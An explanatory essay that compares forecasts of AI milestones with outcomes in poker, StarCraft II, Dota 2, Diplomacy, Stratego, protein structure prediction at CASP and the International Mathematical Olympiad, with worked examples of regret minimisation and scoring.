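Luck makes poker results hard to interpret. In 2015 Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by more than 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but the loss was only on the edge of statistical significance, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021). The big blind is a fixed bet that one player must make before the cards are dealt.

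Claudico's successor, Libratus, played four specialists in heads-up poker in January 2017. Carnegie Mellon University reported that international betting sites put the odds against the program at between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1, and Fortune (2017) reported the same odds when the match began. Those odds imply a 17% to 20% chance of winning, or slightly less after allowing for the bookmakers' margin.

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) reports that Libratus beat four players by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand over 20 days and 120,000 hands, with a statistical significance of 99.98%. That is a total of 17,640 big blinds. Libratus also finished ahead of each player individually.

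A 20% forecast of Libratus's win has a Brier score of 0.64, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The bettors had a reasonable basis for their odds, since Claudico had lost and nobody outside the team had seen Libratus play top professionals. Lee Sedol had likewise judged AlphaGo by an older version. But there were signs of rapid progress. *DeepStack* (2017), a paper released the same month, describes a rival program that had already played professionals at heads-up no-limit.

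### How self-play reduces regret

AlphaGo's way of evaluating positions does not carry over directly to poker, because a position's value there depends on cards the player can't see and on what the opponent can infer from earlier bets. Someone who bets heavily only with strong cards reveals them. A good strategy therefore has to choose some actions at random, for example by bluffing with a certain probability.

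Every two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy and takes each seat equally often will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time.

Counterfactual regret minimisation finds such strategies through self-play. The regret for an action is how much more it would have earned than the action the player took. After each round, the program adds up the regrets for each action and sets the probability of choosing that action next in proportion to its total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, it gives every action the same probability.

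Suppose two copies of a program, A and B, play rock-paper-scissors for one point. In the first round A plays rock and B plays paper, so A scores −1. Paper would have drawn, which gives a regret of 0 − (−1) = 1. Scissors would have won, which gives a regret of 1 − (−1) = 2. In the next round, A chooses its move in proportion to these regrets, playing paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. The table shows three unlucky rounds for A.

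| Round | A plays | B plays | A's total regret for rock, paper, scissors | A's next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

A has reached the equilibrium probabilities here by chance, and the next round will move it away again. But the average of the probabilities each copy has used over all rounds approaches one third for each move in the long run. After three rounds, A's averages are still far from equal, at 17% rock, 39% paper and 44% scissors. If A keeps favouring scissors, B builds up regret for not playing rock and starts to play it more, which gives A a reason to play paper. The upper limit on average regret falls with the square root of the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds.

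Poker has a huge number of decision points, each defined by what the player can see: their own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. The method keeps separate regret totals at each point. To value an action, the program calculates what the action would earn if the player had deliberately steered towards that point, weighting each possible hidden hand by how likely the deal and the opponent's strategy make it. The regret is called "counterfactual" because of this hypothetical weighting. A player's regret over the whole game cannot exceed the sum of the positive regrets at all the decision points, so reducing those regrets moves the average strategies towards equilibrium.

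Full no-limit hold'em is too large to solve this way. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how Libratus first computed a "blueprint" for the overall strategy. When play reached the third betting round, it solved the rest of the hand in more detail, and again after every later bet by its opponent. Overnight, it repaired parts of the blueprint that the professionals had been probing.

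The repairs matter because self-play can leave a strong program with weaknesses that ordinary opponents never find, as KataGo's losses to weak programs showed. An exact equilibrium strategy would have no such weaknesses in heads-up poker, but Libratus used only an approximation. The four professionals had 20 days to find a flaw, compared with Lee Sedol's five games, and still lost heavily.

### Pluribus and the World Series of Poker

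Respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey estimated when AI would play well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Those who were given fixed probabilities and asked for a number of years gave median answers of one year for a 10% chance, three years for 50% and five and a half years for 90%. The three-year median put the date for a 50% chance in mid-2019.

Libratus could not meet this milestone because the World Series' main event is played mostly at tables with many players. In July 2019, Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* presented Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average, so only matches could show how good Pluribus was.

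Pluribus won at poker in two formats, according to Carnegie Mellon University. In one, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, a six-time winner of World Series of Poker events, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. In the other, 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker took turns playing, five at a time, against a single copy for 10,000 hands.

Pluribus gained 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand against five humans, with a standard error of 25. Both figures include a correction called AIVAT, which estimates the effect of luck and removes it. The gain is 1.9 standard errors above zero, and a program that only broke even on average would do that well about 3% of the time. Facebook AI, which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon, says that poker professionals consider the margin decisive. But the statistical evidence is much weaker than for Libratus,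 which played twelve times as many hands and won by a larger margin.

Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that three judges later agreed Pluribus had met the survey's milestone. If it did, the 2016 median forecast was almost exactly right.

Some of that accuracy was luck. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) lists the original answers, and only 20 people gave a date for this item. The middle half of their dates for a 50% chance ranged from two to five years away. Another 17 people, who were asked for the probability by fixed years, were more cautious and gave a median chance of 70% by 2026. Grace and colleagues combined both groups and got a 50% chance within 3.6 years, or by about the start of 2020. Zhang and colleagues combined them differently and got mid-2021. Pluribus therefore arrived on time or up to two years early, depending on the calculation.

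In the 2022 survey, which repeated every task from 2016, researchers predicted the same milestone for 2027, eight years after the judges' date. Alexander reports that a few respondents answered zero years. He suspects that the others chose a number of years based on how hard the task sounded, regardless of the current date. That could explain why the typical answer did not fall to zero, but not why it rose from three years to five.

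Some respondents may not have heard of Pluribus, and others may have taken the question more literally than the judges did. Pluribus had played at tables of six, while the main event can seat nine or ten players at a table. Pluribus also did not adapt to its opponents, so it would miss some of the profit that professionals make from weak players. The 2022 answers are easier to defend on this stricter reading, but it is then unclear whether the 2016 forecast was right.

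### AlphaStar and the dispute over speed

In StarCraft II, players build an economy and an army in real time, usually without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. According to AI Impacts, the 2016 survey's milestone for this game required a system to beat the best human players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen".

Accounts of the median forecast differ. Alexander gives 2020, while Grace and colleagues give a combined figure of six years, or 2022. The survey's results page gives a plain median of five years, or 2021, which matches the answers listed by Zhang and colleagues. Alexander's 2020 is probably a slip, because he gives 2021 for other tasks with a five-year median. Only 12 people answered in this form, so a one-year difference means little.

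Forecasters on Metaculus had a much easier milestone to predict. The question *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional* drew 258 forecasters, whose median date was 8 August 2019. They gave a 50% chance that it would happen between 29 January 2019 and 29 July 2020. The question resolved on 24 January 2019, five days before that period began.

On that day, DeepMind revealed that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals 10–0 the previous month. Newcomb (2019) reports in *Have Hope, Humanity* that one of them, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, then won an eleventh game. AI Impacts (2020) puts him at about 13th in that year's World Championship circuit, so he was a strong professional but not the best in the world.

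The conditions of play explain AlphaStar's ten straight wins better than luck does, since evenly matched sides would produce such a streak only about once in a thousand tries. All the games used one map and one of the game's three factions, and DeepMind fielded a different version of the program in each game, which made it harder for the professionals to learn its habits. The winning versions could also read information from all visible parts of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. In the eleventh game AlphaStar had to use the camera too, and it lost. One loss isn't enough to establish that the camera made the difference, particularly since that version had trained for less time.

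Critics complained mainly about AlphaStar's speed. DeepMind had said that it acted about as fast as people do, and its average rate of commands was lower than that of professionals. But in battles it could issue short bursts of precise commands that no human could match. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thinks the critics were mostly right that it won because of these bursts. He also found a fair comparison harder than it looks, because the average doesn't show the bursts and many of a human player's commands are redundant clicks.

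DeepMind tightened the rules for its next test. AlphaStar had to use a camera view and could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, a limit that one of the professionals from the first matches had approved. It played all three factions against ordinary opponents on the game's European servers. It reached grandmaster rank, in the top 0.15% of the region's 90,000 players, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind said that between 50 and 100 players in the world could probably still beat it (Fortune, 2019).

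AlphaStar could therefore play at a very high level without superhuman speed, but it did not meet the survey's standard because it was weaker than the best players and received structured data about the game instead of video. Alexander and Levermore (2023) both count the milestone as unmet. Levermore scored the survey's forecasts as of February 2023, when the milestone was nearly two years overdue by the median forecast.

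This verdict is open to question because the survey asked only when the task would be feasible, and DeepMind never staged a formal match against the world's best players under the tighter rules. Another year of work might have been enough to win one. The requirement to play from video adds a separate difficulty that DeepMind had not tried to overcome.

### OpenAI Five and the restricted hero pool

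In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base. Every player controls one hero, chosen from more than a hundred with different abilities. The 2016 survey had no item on the game, but in June 2018 OpenAI announced a target of beating a top professional team with its system, OpenAI Five, at that August's world championship, The International. The system lost both games it played there. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

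A company's target may reflect hope more than expectation, so it isn't the same as a forecast. OpenAI had also warned that it might fail. Taken as a forecast, the target was about eight months too early.

Two games are also weak evidence, since a team has a one-in-four chance of winning both against an equal opponent. OpenAI then let the public play the system for several days, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. Most of those opponents were far below OG's level, but they had many chances to find a weakness, and a few teams found ways to win repeatedly.

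The biggest objection to OpenAI Five, OpenAI's Dota 2 system, was the restricted choice of heroes. In early matches both teams had to use the same five. By August 2018 OpenAI had widened the pool to 18 and removed several other restrictions. It also slowed the system's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds, closer to a human's. But the match against OG allowed only 17 heroes, and OpenAI retired the system soon afterwards without playing the full game in public.

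The small hero pool applied to both teams but hurt OG more. Professionals learn how more than a hundred heroes work with and against each other, and much of that knowledge was useless in this match, while OpenAI Five had done nearly all its training within the small pool. Its win is therefore good evidence of teamwork and long-term planning in a reduced version of Dota 2, but it doesn't show that the system could have beaten OG at the full game.

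### Diplomacy and Stratego

Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling a European power in 1901. They negotiate in private and may break any promise, as Meta AI explains on its page about the game. A program that only calculates moves will struggle, because it needs other players' help.

In November 2022 Meta presented Cicero, which combines a language model for negotiation with a separate planning system. It played 40 games in an anonymous online league and scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. It took more than a quarter of the available points, compared with the 14% that each of the seven players would get in an equal split. Cicero also ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. Its opponents were of mixed ability, and players had only a few minutes to negotiate each turn, so Cicero had less need to sustain long conversations.

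The blogger Zvi judged from one sample game that Cicero's tactics were mediocre and its strategy worse. One of Cicero's developers, who had placed third in that year's North American championship, replied that expert players considered its strategy very strong and thought its dialogue had room to improve. If the developer is right, Cicero's score is weaker evidence of negotiating skill than it appears.

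The survey did not cover Diplomacy. The closest thing to a forecast came from one forum user, who said after the announcement that they might have given success a 30% to 45% chance a few weeks earlier.

The survey had no item on Stratego either. In this board game, each side has 40 pieces whose identities are hidden from the opponent, so players have far more hidden information to deal with than in a hand of poker. In 2022, DeepMind's program DeepNash won 84% of 50 ranked games on an online platform and reached third place in the platform's all-time rankings. If the two sides were equally good, a result that lopsided would happen less than once in a million tries. However, the opponents were experienced players on one website, not a selection of the world's best. In late 2025, researchers presented a stronger program, Ataraxos, which cost only a few thousand dollars to train and clearly beat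 one of the most successful Stratego players in history.

### How many were misses?

The table compares four forecasts recorded before the outcome with what happened. It leaves out OpenAI's target for Dota 2, which was not a forecast, and the 2022 poker answers, which came after Pluribus.

| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus beats heads-up specialists | 17% to 20% chance, from betting odds | Won in January 2017 | Early: a mild miss |
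| AI plays well enough to win the World Series of Poker | Median of mid-2019, from the 2016 survey | Pluribus, July 2019 | On time |
| AI impressively defeats a StarCraft II professional | Median of August 2019, from Metaculus | AlphaStar, announced in January 2019 | Slightly early |
| AI matches the best StarCraft II players from video | Median of 2021, from the 2016 survey | Not met by February 2023 | Late: a miss |

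Two of the four forecasts missed, in opposite directions. Neither error was as large as Levy's 19-year error on Go, and Libratus alone is weak evidence of poor forecasting. The two StarCraft forecasts show how much wording matters, since the same program arrived before the date given in one but didn't meet the standard set in the other.

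## Protein structure prediction under blind assessment

One of the best ways to test a scientific prediction is to compare it with a measurement that nobody has published yet. Biologists have tested computer predictions of protein shapes this way since 1994. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most of the test proteins almost as accurately as laboratories could measure them. Some biologists said they had expected this to take another ten years.

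Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. Each is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of about 20 kinds, and folds into a three-dimensional shape that affects what the protein can attach to and therefore what it does. The order of the amino acids determines the shape, but the relationship had "remained elusive for half a century", according to Lupas and colleagues, who helped assess the 2020 predictions.

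Biologists can easily read the order of a protein's amino acids from DNA, but measuring its shape can take months of laboratory work. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024) puts the number of known proteins at a couple of hundred million. In 2020, laboratories added 15,436 structures to the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured shapes, according to an essay on Metaculus. At that rate, measuring every known protein would take about 13,000 years.

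### How CASP judges a prediction

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) takes place every two years. John Moult, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland, led the group that founded it. Before CASP, researchers had often tested their methods on proteins whose shapes they already knew, which made it hard to tell whether a method could predict a structure or had been adjusted to fit the answer.

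CASP (2026) describes the procedure for the latest round, CASP17. Laboratories offer proteins whose shapes they have just measured or are about to measure, and keep the results unpublished. They can do this by ticking a box when depositing a structure in the Protein Data Bank. Over the spring and summer, the organisers release each protein's amino-acid sequence, and research groups submit predicted positions for its atoms by a deadline. The organisers compare these predictions with the measured structures as they become available. Independent assessors, who may not compete in the part they judge, then analyse the results.

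The assessors see a code for each group instead of a name. Senior, Evans and colleagues report in *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* that DeepMind entered the 2018 round as A7D. CASP counted 67,976 predictions from 215 groups in 2020.

The main score is the Global Distance Test total score, or GDT_TS. A computer lays the predicted shape over the measured one as closely as possible, then checks how far the central carbon atom of each amino acid is from its measured position. The score is the average of the percentages of these atoms within each of four cut-offs, which the Belgian research institute VIB gives as 1, 2, 4 and 8 angstroms. An angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of a carbon atom.

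Suppose a protein has only ten amino acids, and the prediction misplaces them by 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.3, 1.7, 2.5, 3.6, 6 and 11 angstroms.

| Cut-off | Atoms within it | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 angstrom | 4 | 40% |
| 2 angstroms | 6 | 60% |
| 4 angstroms | 8 | 80% |
| 8 angstroms | 9 | 90% |

The score is (40 + 60 + 80 + 90) / 4 = 67.5. The real calculation uses the best fit at each cut-off separately, which can raise the result a little. A stricter version, GDT_HA, halves every cut-off and would give the same prediction a score of 47.5.

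A GDT_TS above 90 requires more than 60% of the atoms to be within 1 angstrom of their correct positions. If every atom were between 1 and 2 angstroms out of place, the score would be 75. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who builds prediction systems, puts random predictions at about 20, a roughly correct overall fold at about 50, and an accurate fold at about 70. Scores climb above 90 when the small details are right too, and he counts anything above 95 as within experimental accuracy.

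### The slow years and the first AlphaFold

For some targets, predictors can use the measured shape of a related protein as a template. CASP puts targets without a template in a harder category called free modelling. The Baker Lab's *The first close to atomic-level resolution, blind ab initio structure prediction* describes an early success without a template in the 2004 round, with a typical error of 1.5 angstroms. Such results were rare. A graph in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018) shows that the best free-modelling scores were basically flat for about ten years before 2012.

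Progress resumed when researchers learned to use evolutionary changes in protein sequences. Related species have slightly different versions of the same protein. If a mutation changes one amino acid, a second mutation in one it touches can restore the fit, so touching positions tend to change together. With enough related sequences, a program can find these pairs and infer which parts of the chain lie close together. The technique helped only a little in 2014, because most of the hard targets had few known relatives, but it helped a great deal in 2016.

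The first AlphaFold, which DeepMind entered in CASP13 in 2018, built on earlier programs that had mostly predicted whether two amino acids were within about 8 angstroms of each other. AlphaFold's neural network instead gave a probability for each range of distances between them. The system turned these probabilities into a smooth function that was lowest when the whole shape best fitted the predicted distances, then adjusted the shape step by step to reduce the function's value.

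AlphaFold came first in free modelling by an unusually wide margin. In *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, the blogger automatic-ally (2018) wrote that the best average score rose 18 points, from 40 to about 58. AlQuraishi calculated that this was about 1.8 times the recent average gain per round, while the second-placed group improved by almost exactly that average. He credited roughly half of AlphaFold's improvement to simple ideas that other groups could copy, and half to the engineering of its neural network.

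Few people thought protein structure prediction was close to being solved. The team behind Foldit, a computer game in which players fold proteins, wrote in a post titled *AlphaFold* that the system was a significant step but often struggled with proteins that had very few known relatives.

### AlphaFold 2 and what people had expected

DeepMind redesigned AlphaFold for CASP14 in 2020. The first version had worked from a statistical summary of related sequences, whereas AlphaFold 2 took the sequences themselves as input. It used them to estimate which parts of the chain were close together, used that estimate to determine which sequences to weight most heavily, and repeated the cycle. The same network also produced the final shape, so DeepMind could use errors in that shape to train every stage.

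AlQuraishi reports that AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4 and the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. Only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70. Three of those five proteins were parts of larger complexes, which the system did not try to model. Laboratories had studied the other two with a technique that can show flexible proteins that lack a single well-defined shape.

Most of the evidence that this came early comes from people saying afterwards that they were surprised. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory wrote that week that a solution had "still seemed a long way off". According to Why Evolution Is True's *Has the problem of protein folding been solved* (2020), people had thought AI would take at least ten years to become about as good as experiments, but the post does not name them. Surprise can also make people remember their earlier expectations as more pessimistic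 than they were. The 2016 AI Impacts survey had no question about proteins.

A few estimates can be dated to before CASP14, and all of them are extrapolated from AlphaFold's 2018 result. The table lists them with two expectations that people reported after the assessment.

| Source | Written | Expectation | How early AlphaFold 2 was |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlQuraishi | December 2018 | Average of about 85 in free modelling in 2022, if AlphaFold's pace continued | About two years |
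| automatic-ally | December 2018 | About two more gains of AlphaFold's size before the score reaches 100, which implies 2022 | About two years, though 92 is short of 100 |
| KDnuggets | July 2019 | About 85 in roughly four years, at AlphaFold's pace | Two to three years |
| AlQuraishi, recalling 2018 | December 2020 | Above 90 for most targets in the late 2020s | Six years or more |
| Why Evolution Is True | December 2020 | At least ten more years | At least ten years |

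The three earlier estimates amount to little more than one independent estimate. The blogger was working from AlQuraishi's post, and the figures in KDnuggets' *A Summary of DeepMind's Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* (2019) are so close to AlQuraishi's that they probably came from his post too. His estimate was also conditional on the trend continuing, and he saw "no real reason to believe" that it would without new ideas. He thought some people had left the 2018 conference too optimistic, because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

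His later recollection is more credible than most because he refused the credit when some people on Twitter quoted his 2018 post as a correct prediction. It is also consistent with what he wrote in 2018, since a score of 85 means that the overall fold is right and a score above 90 requires the details as well. The result took about half the time allowed by his written estimate and about a fifth of the time allowed by the remembered one, which is close to the quarter that Minerva took on MATH.

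Extending the trend after CASP13 would have predicted part of the gain. AlQuraishi noted that the rise from 2014 to 2016 had been about as large as AlphaFold's, so there had been two gains of about 18 points in a row. A third would have brought the average to about 76 in 2020, whereas AlphaFold 2 scored 92.4. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the trend's shortfall, because 76 is an average for the hard targets and 92.4 is a median for all of them. But even after hearing that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, AlQuraishi guessed a median of only about 80.

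As in Go, the rest of the field followed the trend more closely than DeepMind did. In 2018 AlQuraishi expected a typical error of 4 angstroms by 2022, and he later thought this looked about right for the next-best group. AlphaFold 2's typical error in 2020 was 1.6 angstroms.

Forecasters recorded a proper probability a year later, for the next round. In Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021), 127 forecasters gave a 90% chance that DeepMind or another company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, would win in 2022. DeepMind did not enter and no Alphabet company won, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.81. The essay's own estimate was 40%, for a score of 0.16, mainly because its author doubted that Alphabet would take part. The crowd's error was therefore more about whether DeepMind would enter than about what its technology could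 do.

### Whether the data contained the answers

AlphaFold 2 trained on the Protein Data Bank and needed databases of related sequences to make its predictions. These data supplied much of the information, but they did not include the test answers, because the laboratories had not yet released the target structures.

Why Evolution Is True reports that AlphaFold 2 also predicted the shapes of four protein domains (self-contained parts of a protein) that researchers had not finished working out. Participants at the conference showed that its predictions could help crystallographers interpret their X-ray measurements. AlphaFold 2 could not have provided this help by merely copying finished results.

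The other groups could use the same public data as AlphaFold 2's developers. On some targets the next-best prediction scored about 20, no better than a random guess, while AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90. The data were therefore not enough to predict these structures accurately without a better method.

Protein structure prediction may have been an easier problem than biologists had assumed. AlQuraishi wrote that in 2018 he might have said an error as low as 1.6 angstroms was impossible without simulating the physics of the atoms. AlphaFold 2 reached it by learning from known protein shapes and sequences, and he concluded that in some ways "protein structure prediction is easier than we anticipated".

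*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., December 2026) also suggests how much the data matter. It tested coding agents, general-purpose AI systems that write and run programs, on predicting protein structures within a fixed time. The agents did reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases, and far worse without it. However, these agents came years after DeepMind published its method, so their success does not show that the data would have been enough in 2018.

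If the targets had been easy because they resembled known structures, other groups should have scored highly too. AlphaFold 2 did well even on proteins for which no known structure matched the whole shape. AlQuraishi had worried that 2020 might have been an easy year, but the organisers measured the targets' difficulty and found them harder than those of the previous few rounds. He also thinks CASP's free-modelling targets are harder than most structures in the Protein Data Bank.

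The objection is partly right about smaller pieces. AlQuraishi thinks laboratories have probably already seen, at least roughly, every kind of fragment that proteins contain, which would make a new protein largely a new arrangement of familiar parts. This applies as much to the proteins biologists want to study as to those in the contest, so it too supports the easier-task explanation and does not reveal a flaw in the test.

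CASP's starting scores were also fairly unlikely to be artificially low, because many experienced groups had competed in earlier rounds, although no team with DeepMind's resources had entered before 2018. AlQuraishi thought the first AlphaFold team would probably not have found its simple final design without the staff and computing power to try many ideas quickly.

### What "solved" meant

In late 2020, CASP organiser Moult said that "in some sense, the problem is solved," according to Nature's *After AlphaFold* (2022). The organisers meant the problem of predicting the shape of a single protein chain. Critics replied that this left out much of what people call protein folding.

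AlQuraishi accepted the word "solved" but noted that people confuse predicting the shape of a single protein chain with predicting how several chains fit together, which alternative shapes a protein can take, or how a chain moves as it folds. Even for single chains, AlphaFold 2 needed related sequences and did not handle proteins that depend on metals or partner molecules to hold their shape. It was also trained mostly on crystal structures, and a protein may have a different shape in a living cell.

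He defended the word by distinguishing engineering problems, where experts know which pieces they need even if assembling them takes enormous effort, from scientific problems, where nobody knows whether there is a way to solve them. He thought AlphaFold 2 had turned most of the remaining problems into engineering, except for the folding process itself and perhaps the alternative shapes. He also predicted that going from single chains to complexes of several chains would be easier than solving single chains had been.

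CASP15, in 2022, largely confirmed that prediction. According to Proteopedia's *Theoretical models*, the success rate for the overall fold and the contact surfaces of complexes rose from 31% to 90%, mainly because groups built DeepMind's method for complexes into their own systems. There were still severe failures, such as one very large protein for which the best prediction scored only 24.

Predictions of single protein chains remained accurate on new targets. In *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that the 2024 entrants did not miss the fold of any target, and described fold prediction for single domains as "nearly solved". The 2020 result therefore does not look like the product of a flawed test.

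Other kinds of target remained difficult. CASP's organisers describe the results of 2024 as suggesting a plateau:

- **Immune complexes**, such as an antibody attached to its target, are a major failure area. An antibody develops within one animal's lifetime, so related species carry no record of the two molecules changing together.
- **RNA**, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds, has proved no easier for deep learning than for older methods in most cases. Both fail badly when no similar structure is known.
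- **Ligands**, small molecules such as drugs that attach to proteins, often end up in positions less accurate than an experiment would give, especially when there are few similar examples.

All three are hardest when there are few evolutionary clues or similar structures. AlphaFold 2 had seemed to handle proteins with few known relatives well, but the organisers still list such proteins among the critical weaknesses of current methods. These limits fit the easier-task explanation because they show that high accuracy on ordinary single chains did not require a general understanding of how molecules fit together.

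The dispute over the word "solved" affects which forecasts count as misses. AlQuraishi expected scores above 90 for single chains in the late 2020s, and AlphaFold 2 reached them years early. A forecast about every problem on his list would still be open.

The CASP17 conference opened in Rome at the end of November 2026. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a Xinhua news article, reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin ranked first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system gathers additional evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best candidate. The article gives rankings but no accuracy scores, so it does not show whether predictions of immune complexes have improved since 2024.

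## Olympiad mathematics on newly set problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students that began in 1959. Each country sends a team of up to six, who work alone on six new problems in algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. They write full proofs over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Coordinators mark each solution out of seven, for a maximum score of 42. About 8% of contestants win gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Medals depend on rank, so the score needed for gold varies from year to year. It was 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026.

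The organisers look for original problems and keep them secret until the exam, so a system trained before then cannot have seen the answers. A model released around the time of the contest may still have older training data. Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026, the month of that year's IMO, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's knowledge cutoff as May.

A model may still have seen similar problems. In a discussion titled *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, one commenter guessed that anyone who had read every published olympiad problem would recognise a couple of the problems in a new paper. Others replied that the best contestants prepare the same way, some using dozens of books. Training on old problems gives a model more practice than any student could get, but it still has to adapt what it has learned to a new problem and write a proof.

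### Forecasts of a gold medal

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who study the risks of AI, disagreed about how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) defines the question as whether an AI built before the contest could win gold, within its time limits, at the IMO of 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at at least 16%, which Christiano then treated as exactly 16%.

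Yudkowsky and Christiano staked no money. The winner would gain credit as a forecaster, measured in bits as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two men had given the outcome. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn log<sub>2</sub>(16/8) = 1 bit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn log<sub>2</sub>(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit, because both men had expected that outcome.

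Christiano also put a 4% chance on an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years. He had to define "hardest" before seeing the problems. He chose problem 6, but said he would use problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. He thought machines could solve many geometry problems and inequalities by brute calculation.

Other forecasts from 2022 varied widely. In a forecasting tournament that year, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, were much more optimistic. Soon after a market on the bet opened, one trader pushed its price down from 58% to 40%. An AI won gold in 2025, so Christiano's 8% has a Brier score of 0.85, Yudkowsky's 16% scores 0.71, and a 40% forecast scores 0.36.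 The market price should get somewhat less weight, because correcting it meant committing play money for years.

Expectations had shifted a long way before the result. The market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 69% after an AI reached the silver standard in July 2024. By June 2025 it was at 58%, according to Manifold's *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO*, while a separate market on the 2025 contest alone stood at 45%. The two prices should have been almost equal, since only one contest remained, but some traders may have been unsure about the deadline. Christiano explains on the first market's page that Yudkowsky had first spoken of the ability existing "by the end of 2025", whereas the agreed terms required an AI built before the contest.

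Metaculus forecasters were predicting a harder milestone. *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) requires an open-source system and counts only the most recent IMO. In October 2024 the median forecast was July 2026, with quartiles of March 2025 and October 2028. In early July 2025 the median was June 2026. A related question, listed on Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023), covered any publicly available language model and had a median of 10 January 2026.

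### Results from 2024 to 2026

| Year | Developer and system | Points | Time taken | Who marked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Up to three days for a problem | No official marking |
| 2025 | OpenAI, an experimental language model | 35 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Three former IMO medallists |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Within the contest's limit | IMO coordinators |
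| 2026 | Huawei, Celia | 42 | Within a set limit | IMO organisers |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu, dots-note-3.0 | 42 | Within a set limit | IMO organisers |

In 2024 the systems worked in formal languages such as Lean. Experts translated the problems into these languages and translated the finished proofs back. The 2025 systems read the official problems and wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical English. DeepMind's model explored several approaches in parallel and combined them before answering. Luong and Lockhart also say DeepMind trained it further on theorem-proving data and gave it a collection of good solutions and general hints about IMO problems.

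OpenAI said it had not built its model specially for the contest. Alexander Wei, a researcher at the company, wrote that the model had no tools or internet access, in a statement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025). OpenAI had former medallists mark the proofs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

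The Express Tribune reported that the IMO officially worked with AI developers for the first time that year. The coordinators certified DeepMind's results, among others. The difference in marking matters less than it may seem, because outside readers could check the proofs OpenAI published, and the coordinators confirmed DeepMind's solutions without examining the system or how the company had run it. For both results, readers have to rely on the developer's word that the model worked alone and kept to the time limit.

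The same applies to the first officially judged perfect scores, which Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced in July 2026. The organisers gave companies the problems only after the students had finished, and Xiaohongshu said the rules banned human help, according to an AFP story in The Standard. Seven of the 666 students got full marks.

Yudkowsky won the bet. The Manifold market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result. Christiano's other forecast held up, because no AI solved the hardest problem of 2025 and the 2024 systems had taken too long to qualify.

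### How hard the 2025 paper was

A new exam can still be easier than usual. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI checked whether the 2025 exam was, using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. Chen's scale runs from 5 for a very easy IMO problem to 50 for one he calls "brutal". The table also shows the average points that two publicly available models earned in tests by Balunovic and colleagues.

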